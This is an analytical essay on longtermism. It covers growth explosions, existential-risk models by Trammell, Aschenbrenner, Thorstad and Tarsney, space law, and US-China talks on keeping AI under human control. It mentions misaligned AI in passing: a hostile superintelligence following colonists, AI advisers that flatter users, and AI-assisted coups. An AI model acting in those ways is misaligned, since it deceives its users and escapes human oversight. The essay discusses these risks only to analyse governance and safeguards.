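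Expansion through space makes some disasters much less dangerous and others much more so. If 1,000 settlements each have an independent 1 per cent chance of collapsing in a given century, they will practically never all collapse together. But distance doesn't help if one settlement can launch something that destroys the rest. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing this in a century, the total chance is about 0.1 per cent with 1,000 settlements and 63 per cent with a million. Nobody could keep watch over a million settlements scattered across the galaxy, so the best time to prevent such a disaster might be before the settlers leave, while one authority can still inspect every ship.

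Steady exponential growth would only delay the approach to a limit, since physics prevents today's growth rates from lasting more than a few thousand years at most. Lock-in could come sooner. Vinding points out that particular values could also become locked in while growth was slow, and that people might influence this more easily because they would have more time to gain knowledge and resources. Someone alive today would take part in only the first few decisions, but could help prepare later generations for the rest.

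Stagnation is the safest path if all the danger comes from inventing things, but it is eventually fatal if any state risk remains. With a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a stagnant civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 700 years and roughly a one-in-22,000 chance of lasting 10,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924 conditions. The yearly risk might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If such shocks kept recurring, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

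### What would a year's head start be worth?

Some people who want to help distant generations try to speed up economic growth, hoping the gains will compound. If growth is about to explode, the gains could be enormous for a while. A billion dollars of extra growth today might make the economy a trillion dollars larger in twenty years. But the economy would soon reach the same physical limits it would have reached anyway, and after that almost none of the head start would remain.

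How much a head start matters depends on what comes next. If civilisation reaches a plateau, getting there a year sooner adds one year at that level. If the plateau lasts a million years, that year is worth about a millionth of the whole future, as much as reducing the chance of losing that future by one in a million. If civilisation instead expands through space for a million years and its value per year grows with the cube of time, a year's head start is worth about four millionths of the whole future.

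The argument holds for any growth path that reaches a limit early in a very long future, with or without an explosion. But it fails if exponential growth never ends. At 2 per cent a year, starting a year earlier would make every later year 2 per cent richer, and that gain of about 2 per cent of everything that followed could easily rival the value of reducing the risk of extinction. The mathematics is correct, but the objection requires growth that physical limits rule out and assumes that people's lives keep improving in proportion to their wealth. Speeding up growth could still matter greatly in the long run if it changed the chance of a catastrophe.

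### Could faster growth make catastrophe less likely?

Aschenbrenner's short answer, in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, is that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". Trammell and Aschenbrenner work this out for state risk. Let *A* be the level of technology and *δ(A)* the yearly risk of living at that level. The risk that accumulates over all time is

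∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

Civilisation passes through each level of technology once, and the faster it advances, the less time it spends exposed to the risks at that level. If more advanced technology eventually makes life safe enough for the total risk across all levels to be finite, advancing faster lowers that total. If the total is infinite, a catastrophe is eventually certain, so a temporary speed-up can't make it more likely.

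Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that advanced technology would make life safe by making people rich. Someone who already has plenty gains little from extra consumption and has more to lose in a catastrophe, so a rich society should be willing to pay more for safety. Risk would then rise as dangerous technologies appear and fall once people are rich enough to control them. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists use to describe pollution.

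In one example simulation, the risk of a man-made catastrophe is about 0.1 per cent a year today and rises for roughly another 25 years before falling. The chance of avoiding such a catastrophe forever is about 65 per cent. A sudden jump to the technology of ten years from now would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The outcome depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The parameter *γ*, set at 1.5, measures this. If *γ* is above 1, the yearly risk falls exponentially in the long run and civilisation may survive indefinitely. If *γ* is exactly 1, the risk falls in proportion to 1/*t*, which is just too slow for anyone to survive forever. If *γ* is below 1, the risk never falls to zero, because the planner keeps choosing to spend more on consumption.

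The case for speed is weaker for transition risk. Leaving policy aside, suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the pace of invention raised to the power *ζ*. If *ζ* is 1, doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of dangerous years, so the total stays the same. If *ζ* is 2, doubling the pace doubles the total. An AI-driven explosion could resemble the second case if inventions arrived faster than anyone could test them, or if two dangerous inventions interacted before people understood either.

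A newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) makes a stronger argument, concluding that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

But these results assume that governments spend about as much on safety as they should. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse them. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner, gave a reason to expect such a failure. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear, so even a very rich country might build a doomsday weapon because its neighbour had one.

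In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad adds that money can't always buy safety. For example, technology that could deflect large asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it, and some researchers think developing it would do more harm than good. Thorstad also objected that risk in Aschenbrenner's earlier draft came from consumption, whereas the worst dangers come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their later model avoids this problem. A commenter on *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post of Thorstad's argument, thought the earlier draft's result depended mostly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and quickly.

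If the Kuznets curve is right, most of the danger comes early, and later generations will be rich enough to protect themselves. The objection about rivalry suggests this may be true only where one government is in charge or rivals have learned to trust each other. Two rich powers on a plateau could face a small risk of war every year as long as both existed.

### Is the danger temporary?

Ord thinks humanity is living through a dangerous period that could soon end. Carl Sagan called it the time of perils, when a civilisation has gained the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to limit that power. Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at one in six. If the same risk returned every century, humanity would have little hope of a long future.

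Thorstad shows why people who consider the present very dangerous need the danger to end. In a simple model based on Ord's work, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) / r.

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 999 if it is 0.1 per cent. Yet reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in both cases, because when risk is high, the reduction saves more lives this century, but the people it saves are less likely to have descendants for long.

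Reducing this century's risk is worth far more if risk is high only for a while. Thorstad calculates the value of reducing it by a tenth, assuming that risk stays at 20 per cent per century until the perilous period ends. The table shows the results, with value measured in centuries like this one.

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
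|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk has to be very low. Thorstad gives the example of someone with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person should spend a lot on staying alive. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they would be better off enjoying the time they have.

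Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a sharp fall in risk. People may become wiser and cooperate more, but this seems unlikely to make risk hundreds of times lower. For example, China and India each have more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so even a government that cared equally about everyone alive would care about fewer than seven times as many people as either country's government does now.

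Settling other planets doesn't solve the problem quickly either. It would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only about one in 10,000 per century. An engineered disease could travel to Mars with a passenger, and a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth could follow the colonists there. Settlements around distant stars would be safer, but they might take thousands of years to build.

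*High risk, low reward* sets aside in a footnote the possibility that AI could end the time of perils by putting one agent in charge of managing every existential risk. For anyone who expects a singularity, that is the most important possibility. An unopposed and competent system could lower the risk of extinction very quickly by banning dangerous weapons and enforcing the ban everywhere. But the simple model counts only extinction as a catastrophe, so a permanent world government that prevented extinction but treated most people cruelly would pass Thorstad's test for ending the time of perils despite being a terrible failure.

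The time of perils also makes lasting reductions in later risk very valuable. Suppose the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 per cent per century. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. Permanently reducing the later risk by only a fortieth, from 0.1 to 0.0975 per cent, is worth about as much. But at that level of risk, civilisation lasts about 100,000 years on average after the perils end, and few things people do today could be expected to reduce risk for that long.

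### How long would an early success last?

Preventing a catastrophe this century has little effect on the distant future if another catastrophe soon follows. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2022) calculates how frequent such later catastrophes could be before it would be better to focus on the near future.

Tarsney compares spending a million dollars on public health, which provides about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years. Tarsney assumes that if all of humanity worked only on reducing this risk for those thousand years, it could raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney calls this estimate very pessimistic because early work on a neglected problem probably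 achieves more than the average.

After the year 3022, an event may cancel the difference that the donation made. Tarsney calls this an exogenous nullifying event. In a negative one, humanity survives until 3022 because of the donation but dies out later. In a positive one, humanity dies out despite every effort, but another intelligent species evolves on Earth or arrives from space and takes its place. After either kind of event, the future no longer depends on whether humanity survived until 3022.

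If these events happen at a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e⁻ʳᵗ. The expected value of the donation is

p ∫ V(t) e⁻ʳᵗ dt,

where *p* is the increase in the chance of survival and *V(t)* is how much better each year is with a civilisation than without one. Even a small *r* matters, because e⁻ʳᵗ eventually shrinks faster than any settlement of space can grow.

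In Tarsney's steady-state model, humanity stays on Earth and produces 6 billion years of healthy life each year until the planet becomes uninhabitable in 500 million years. The donation's expected value is then roughly 0.00012/*r* years of healthy life. It exceeds the 10,000 years from public health only if *r* is below about 0.000000012 a year, or one cancelling event every 83 million years on average. Tarsney considers this condition extremely demanding, since new intelligent species might evolve on Earth more often than that.

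The cubic-growth model adds settlement of other stars, which starts in 3022 and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports an average of 300 million people. The threshold rises more than 11,000-fold, to about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. The donation can do more good in this model because a civilisation that survives the first few thousand years keeps gaining new stars.

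Both thresholds depend on cautious estimates. If a million dollars reduced the risk by one in ten billion and the solar system later supported a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, the steady-state threshold would rise to 0.006 a year. But whether *p* = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ is right matters less than how many powers of ten *r* might span. In the cubic model, reducing *r* from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 makes the donation about 10,000 times as valuable.

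Tarsney therefore thinks we shouldn't rely on a single best guess for *r*. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles space and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is at most one in a million. Together, these chances are enough to make the donation about 47 times as valuable as public health, even if it does almost nothing in every other case. But the result then depends on a one-in-a-million scenario, and even there the donation has only a tiny chance of making any difference. Tarsney leaves open whether people should let such small probabilities decide what they do.

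For late failures, the important quantity is *r*. A high *r* means more catastrophes after 3022, and each one cancels the benefit of earlier successes, so early safety work is less valuable. Tarsney's model treats *r* as fixed whatever the donor does. Lowering it permanently would have an enormous benefit, but the importance of *r* doesn't show that anyone today can lower it.

Survival would also give later people evidence about *r*. Suppose *r* is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million. If 10,000 years pass without a cancelling event, the chance that the higher figure is right falls from 50 per cent to less than 0.005 per cent. People would then have good reason to expect less danger from then on, even if the world had become no safer.

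*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes a much higher rate, a 2 per cent chance each year that historical trends stop applying. At that rate, the chance that they last a thousand years is about one in 600 million. This rate isn't directly comparable with *r* because it covers changes that leave a policy's effects intact but make them impossible to predict. For example, a singularity could end every trend that economists now rely on and still leave a well-built institution standing, even though its builders couldn't have known that it would survive.

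### Might the most influential time come later?

MacAskill argued in 2019 that the most influential time is probably still ahead. By influence he meant how much good a given amount of money or work can do if people use it now instead of saving it. Civilisation might last a million years, or 10,000 centuries, so it would be surprising if this century were the most influential. Later people will also know more. Someone in 1600 who wanted to protect the distant future wouldn't have known about nuclear weapons or AI, and people in 2400 may see similar gaps in today's ideas. MacAskill concluded that it might be better to save money and build up knowledge for later generations.

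Ord and others replied that the centuries shouldn't all start with the same chance of being the most influential. A decisive event, such as extinction or lock-in, can end everyone's influence, and earlier centuries are more likely to come before it. For example, if each century has a 1 per cent chance of such an event, the chance of one in this century is 1 per cent rather than 0.01 per cent. Direct evidence also matters. Karnofsky argues that growth can't continue at today's rate for 10,000 years, which suggests that the present is unusual whatever happens next, although an unusual century needn't be the most influential one.

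The growth path affects how much weight to give either argument. Under steady growth, the next few centuries may look fairly similar, and people can save money and learn while they wait. In an explosion, most of the inventions in history might arrive within one lifetime, so counting centuries would badly understate the number of dangerous choices in that lifetime. But if the danger comes mainly from time passing, a million quiet years on the plateau after the explosion could still contain more decisive choices than the explosion did.

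MacAskill's point about knowledge also holds only while people can still act on what they learn. A historian in 3000 might know which clause of the founding constitution was wrong but have no way to change it. Saving for that historian would be useless unless the savers had also kept the constitution open to amendment. MacAskill now gives much more weight to the near future than the one-in-10,000 starting point would suggest. He estimates that about a third of the variance in the future's value will disappear this century, but that still leaves most of it for later.

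### Thousands of years of change in one lifetime

A steady state that seems far away may arrive while people alive today can still influence it. Vinding calculates that if the economy doubled every 15 days, as Hanson has suggested it might, growth that would take 3,000 years at today's rate would take less than 30 years. If politics and culture changed as quickly, someone who helped write a treaty at the start could still be working on it when the balance of power stopped changing.

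This helps only if influence fades with time rather than with change. Suppose a group founds an institution and loses half of its remaining influence over it every 25 years, as members die and their successors forget what they wanted. The founders have practically no influence left after 3,000 years, but they still have about 44 per cent after 30. If their influence instead halves with each major upheaval, and 120 upheavals have to happen before the world settles down, they end up with practically none whether those upheavals take 30 years or 3,000.

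Both kinds of loss seem likely. Death and forgetting take time, but a new technology can suddenly make an institution useless. Founders who are still alive can repair the institution after each upheaval. With 120 upheavals in 30 years, they would have about three months for each repair, including time to understand what had changed. If the same 120 upheavals were spread over 3,000 years, their successors would have 25 years for each repair, but might no longer want to make it.

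## Which later failures can be worked on now?

The founders of an institution may keep some influence over it through a singularity, but they could waste that influence on a problem that later people would have solved without them. A simple rule allows for this. The value of acting now against a later failure is

P × s × c × L.

Here *P* is the chance of the failure if no one takes the measure, and *s* is the share of that chance that the measure removes. Later people might supply some of the benefit anyway, so *c* is the share they wouldn't supply. *L* is the loss if the failure happens.

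Suppose a failure has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and a new law would cut that to 9.9 per cent. If nobody could do the same later, passing the law now reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If later people would achieve 90 per cent of that reduction anyway, passing it now adds only 0.01 points. But if the chance to pass the law disappears before those people can use it, passing it now adds the full 0.1 points, however capable they are.

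*P* has to include the chance that the world reaches the point where the failure could happen. If a failure has a 20 per cent chance of happening after a good singularity, and the singularity has a 50 per cent chance of going well, *P* is 10 per cent.

Later people also may not do everything they could. If they could supply 90 per cent of the benefit but have only an even chance of trying, they would supply 45 per cent on average. That makes *c* 0.55 instead of 0.1.

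The term *s*, which is negative for a bad measure, is the hardest to estimate because an early measure has to survive until it is needed. A law with a 1 per cent chance of repeal each year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about a one-in-23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. A measure is therefore much more promising if it needs to last only until one decision, such as who may send the first ship to another star.

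MacAskill's case for working on the quality of the future, in the opening essay of Forethought's series, is mostly about *P* and *L*. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and a surviving civilisation achieves 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible future. Removing all the risk to survival would gain 2 per cent of that value. Making every surviving civilisation as good as possible would gain 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. But this advantage disappears if the same amount of work removes a 36 times smaller share of the shortfall in quality than of the risk to survival. MacAskill calls uncertainty about what anyone can achieve the strongest argument against his view.

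### When help would come too late

Section 5 of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mostly lists reasons why *c* might be high even if superintelligence is aligned and willing to help.

Some problems arise before AI can help solve them. AI may be able to distort public debate before it can help anyone govern that debate, and an AI-assisted coup could also happen before such help is available. People can sometimes delay a problem they can't yet solve. For example, governments could agree that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems for now, and use the time to ask superintelligent advisers how to divide up those systems.

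People set the rules for other problems before those problems arise. Governments are now working out norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many drones they build in the 2030s. Such rules can also persist, as in space law, where the last significant international agreement stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Time lags matter too. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much if human governments still have to agree. A finance minister who first hears of an intelligence explosion when it begins may not have time to learn enough to choose well between two pieces of good advice. Political terms and chief executives' tenures usually last years, and replacing someone can take months or longer. If an intelligence explosion takes two years, many of the people in charge at the start will still be in charge at the end.

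MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that AI researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. The threat works only while employers need the researchers. That period may already be ending, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. But METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training, which suggests that the researchers who make them still have some bargaining power.

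### A sure fifth, or a one-in-five chance of everything

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing that whichever of them "wins the race" to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They say both would value a guaranteed 20 per cent of power more than a 20 per cent chance of all of it.

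This is true of anyone who values each extra bit of power less than the last. Suppose a government values a share *x* of all power at √x. The guaranteed fifth is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × √1 = 0.2. The government would even prefer a guaranteed 5 per cent to the gamble, because any share above 4 per cent is worth more than 0.2.

The favourite can gain as well. With these preferences, a government that has a probability *p* of winning everything will accept any share above p², and its rival will accept any share above (1 − p)². That leaves

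1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

to bargain over. If the favourite has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it needs at least 64 per cent of the power and its rival needs 4 per cent, so they can divide the other 32 per cent however they like. If the favourite's chance rises to 99 per cent, only 2 per cent is left. Once it has won, it has no selfish reason to offer anything.

The bargain depends heavily on what we assume a share of power is worth. A fifth of the world's wealth would make any country rich, but a country with a fifth of the world's military power might be at the mercy of the country with the rest. If a share *x* is worth x², the guaranteed fifth is worth only 0.04 while the gamble is still worth 0.2, so both sides would rather race. A workable agreement therefore has to make the smaller share safe to hold. It also has to bind the winner, who will by then have a strong incentive to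 break it and may be able to.

A similar bargain within one country may be easier. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. But once it becomes clear which group could do it, its members will probably object to new restrictions.

### Better advice, sooner, for more people

Early work can also improve the help people get from AI later. Researchers can collect data and write well-defined questions now so that AI becomes useful on a particular problem a few months sooner, which could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion. In early 2025, civil servants working on sensitive matters in the United States and Britain couldn't easily use the most powerful AI models available to the public. Governments can change their procurement rules and train staff before a crisis, but they would struggle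 to do either during one.

Who gets the advice also matters. If only the heads of a few AI companies can consult a superintelligence, nobody else will be able to argue with them on equal terms, and it may become hard to hold them to account.

The adviser's character can also be worked on now. An AI adviser might help a politician with any legal scheme for staying in office, or only with plans that benefit the public. It might flatter its users or challenge them. AI companies make many of these choices in a model specification, a document that describes how their systems should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI that must both obey the US Constitution and follow the president's orders. If an order might be unconstitutional, how sure does the AI have to be before it refuses? It would be much better to settle this before a president gives such an order.

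Better advice would slightly reduce the chance of many failures, including ones nobody has thought of. It would also lower *c* for everything else, because well-advised people need less help from earlier generations. To that extent, better advice would make other early work less valuable.

Some problems can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology and technology for changing people's preferences to arrive late in the intelligence explosion, so they see limited value in preparing for either now. They would still like a few people to become experts, in case these technologies affect other problems. Preference-shaping is a slightly awkward example, since MacAskill elsewhere describes it as a way for rulers to make their values permanent. But even a very serious problem can be left to later people, provided they will have the time and freedom to deal with it.

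### Would research find the answers?

In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk and philanthropy, lists eight problems that could remain after people have solved alignment, including misuse, gradual disempowerment, the welfare of AI systems, and being wrong about ethics. Dickens argues that the usual response, writing a research agenda and funding people to work through it, won't succeed if transformative AI arrives within a decade. He says nobody can tell how much progress they are making on such questions, and philosophers have made little progress on some comparable problems in 300 years.

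Dickens adds that getting even one of these problems wrong could make the future catastrophic. If research had an independent 50 per cent chance of solving each of the eight in time, the chance of solving them all would be 0.4 per cent. Guaranteeing a solution to one would raise that only to 0.8 per cent.

The arithmetic is very different if the problems do separate damage. Suppose each unsolved problem removes an eighth of the future's value. Guaranteeing a solution to a problem that otherwise has an even chance of being solved would then gain about 6 per cent of that value. A permanent tyranny probably wouldn't do this kind of separate damage, but a cruel law about digital minds might, since it could cause vast suffering in one part of civilisation without ruining everything else.

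Dickens considers four alternatives. The first is to research which approach is best, which is useful for a while, but people soon have to choose one. The second is to pause frontier AI development until people know how to solve these problems. Dickens thinks the case for a pause is in one way stronger here than for alignment, because AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment and mostly ignore the other problems. But the case is also weaker in that most people care little about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, so humans given more time might do no better than an aligned superintelligence.

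The third option is to build roughly human-level AI, use it to work on the problems, and stop before superintelligence. This still requires a pause, at the moment when stopping would be hardest. Without a pause, all the work would have to be done after AI becomes very useful but before it controls everything. Dickens expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so the intelligence explosion would probably start before the philosophy was finished.

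The fourth is to steer superintelligence towards solving philosophy. Experts can tell that Kant is a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but they may not be able to tell whether he is better than Hume, so it is unclear how anyone would train a system to surpass both. The system would also have to act on its conclusions. Factory farming continues even though nearly all moral philosophers agree that it is wrong. Dickens knew of nobody working on this full-time, and AI companies would have to adopt whatever such work produced.

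Dickens ends up favouring a pause, but doubts that it is achievable or would necessarily help. President Trump's comments after a summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026 support the doubt about whether a pause is achievable. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

One commenter replied that most of the eight problems are questions of governance rather than deep philosophy, and that changing who will hold power takes campaigns. This seems right about several of the problems, and it limits what Dickens's argument shows. For example, people can insist that the first law about digital minds expire after 20 years without knowing what rights digital minds should have. Dickens's reasoning counts heavily against trying to find final answers now, but it is a good argument for measures that keep a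 question open.

Owen Cotton-Barratt goes further, doubting that anyone today can help people who live after the last era of human mistakes. He says that even people in that era will understand their problems much better than anyone can today and will have better tools, so planning in detail for particular scenarios is inefficient. To help people in that era, he suggests improving the basic theory of subjects such as bargaining, and developing helpful technologies before dangerous ones. He also suggests seeking influence on behalf of good values, though this makes him nervous because people easily overrate their own values.

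Cotton-Barratt thinks both *s* and *c* in the rule are close to zero for distant failures. He is surely right about failures that depend on details. For example, nobody alive today could draft a boundary settlement for two star systems. But an amendment clause helps later people change whatever they need to, even if its drafters didn't foresee the problem.

### Space law

A rule about who may claim the stars is one of the best things to work on early. The first claims could be permanent if territory in space is easier to defend than to attack, and the rule needs to last only until people agree on how claims should be made. Later people could in principle write the rule themselves, since superintelligence will probably exist before the first launches, but by then one country might be so far ahead that it had no reason to accept any rule.

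Governments are already writing new principles, though only for space resources in general. A United Nations working group has been refining these non-binding principles since March 2025, and they could become the foundation of international law on the subject, according to *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026). The group published a consolidated draft in September 2026 and that month held the first of six sessions planned before April 2027. It hopes to reach consensus in 2027, according to the transcript of the *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026).

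The hardest questions are about ownership. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body, but people disagree about whether mining counts as appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes a proposed clause, which the working group had not agreed on, under which extraction is not "inherently" appropriation. Pavlova and Klyuchnikova's *International Legal and National Aspects of Regulation of Space Resource Extraction Activities* describes laws passed by the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan that let companies own what they extract.

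China's official position, set out in Global Times' *China's Position on Strengthening Outer Space Governance* (2026), is that existing space rules are "increasingly lagging behind" and that the UN should be the main place to write new ones. It also opposes "exclusive" arrangements. This suggests that there will be negotiations to influence, though not that China would accept limits on its own launches.

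In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill proposes that any new law or treaty include a clause making travel beyond the Solar System, or claims to anything there, conditional on international agreement. Another version would allow such travel only for verified scientific purposes. He thinks the clause might meet little resistance, because hardly any government expects to need it. A limit on mining within the Solar System could take effect only once the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Treaty wording can last for decades, and lawyers still have to work with the phrase "the Moon and other celestial bodies" from the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

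*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a space treaty passed now could be a mistake if superintelligence would later have helped people write a better one. This is a good objection to dividing up the stars today, but it hardly applies to a clause that requires everyone to wait, because we would lose almost nothing by waiting.

Such a clause might hold if several powers reached space at about the same time, but it would probably fail if one of them got there several years ahead. The 1967 treaty is encouraging, but for most of the time it has been in force, nobody could make money by breaking it. A country that could gain more than a billion times the energy that reaches Earth would face a far greater temptation, and non-binding principles would give it little reason to resist. The clause would help mainly by making a violation obvious, so that other countries could object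 while they were still strong enough for their objections to matter.

### Limits on handing power to AI

Later people can refuse to give AI irrevocable power at any time until they give it, so *c* may be low unless competition or dependence makes refusing too difficult before anyone has made a decision. Rules that keep each grant of power temporary would be easiest to introduce now, while AI governs very little and leaders of rival AI companies publicly say that humans should stay in charge.

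The United States and China have so far mostly discussed weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The official Chinese summary echoed the statement, but it wasn't clear whether further talks would follow, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported.

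Xi went further at the White House in September 2026, saying the two countries should ensure that AI development is "always under human control". Trump had already posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). The summit still produced a channel for handling AI incidents and a plan for further talks.

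Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese state news agency's account is broader but weaker. In it, Xi tells Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments also have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a human must do.

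The idea has at least survived a change of president, and Trump agreed to something wider than Biden had. But a general who has ten seconds to approve a plan he can't understand would still count as involved, and a country that must wait for his approval may lose to one that doesn't need it. The military agreement also wouldn't stop either country from giving AI permanent control of its courts or its central bank.

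MacAskill's proposal for explicitly temporary commitments would cover more of the later failures. Any major new law or institution would expire after a set term, perhaps 20 years, unless people voted to renew it. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years. The term could be measured in computation instead of years, which might matter a good deal, because AI systems that think a thousand times faster than people would do 20,000 years' worth of human thinking in 20 years.

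Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, is a successful precedent for starting with interim agreements. Its members began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. MacAskill suggests the same approach for AI rights, space resources and any joint project to build AGI.

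If the law that lets an AI system run the hospitals has an expiry date, the system loses its authority unless somebody renews it, whereas under an ordinary law it would keep that authority until somebody took it away. This protection could weaken if renewal became a formality, or if nobody else could run the hospitals any longer. A serious version would therefore require people, or a separate AI system, to take over regularly for a while, much as airline pilots practise flying without the autopilot. Such a rule could plausibly last for decades in a country that already enforces its constitution. It would be much less secure between rivals, because each would suspect the other of skipping the practice.

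### Agreements to share power

By late 2026, the United States and China had announced nothing like the bargain that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. The incident channel might prevent a misunderstanding, but it gives neither side a share of anything. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was ahead in AI by at least a year and perhaps two, and explained that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". In November, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

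Trump's remark is roughly what the veil-of-ignorance calculation predicts. With the √x preferences above, a government that is 95 per cent sure of winning would agree to share only if it kept at least 90 per cent of all power. A deal would still be possible, but there would be much less to bargain over than in an even race. The chance to make this bargain may therefore disappear well before anyone builds superintelligence, so *c* is high. Unfortunately, *s* may be very low, because people outside the two governments have little influence over them and a promise from the winner would be hard to enforce.

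Physical assets might give countries more lasting influence than promises would. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control parts of the supply chain for advanced chips, and chip factories take years to build. MacAskill suggests that America's democratic allies could strengthen this position by building more factories and data centres, so that whoever led in AI would still need them. At least at first, their influence wouldn't depend on the leader keeping its word.

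But rapid growth would erode even this kind of power. Suppose a country owns 20 per cent of the world's computing power and stops building, while everyone else doubles theirs each year. After three years it owns 3 per cent. To keep its influence, it would need a claim on what others build, such as shares in the companies or a treaty right to a fifth of all new chips. It would then depend on the leader's courts or goodwill to collect.

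Sharing power within a country looks more promising. Most politicians can support rules against AI-assisted coups, such as one requiring the government to buy its military AI from several companies, as long as they expect to spend part of their careers in opposition. Companies, courts and parties would also defend the rules from the start, because each would lose something if one leader took control of all the systems. The rules could still fail during a war or a panic, when legislators might vote to put all the systems under a single command for six months.
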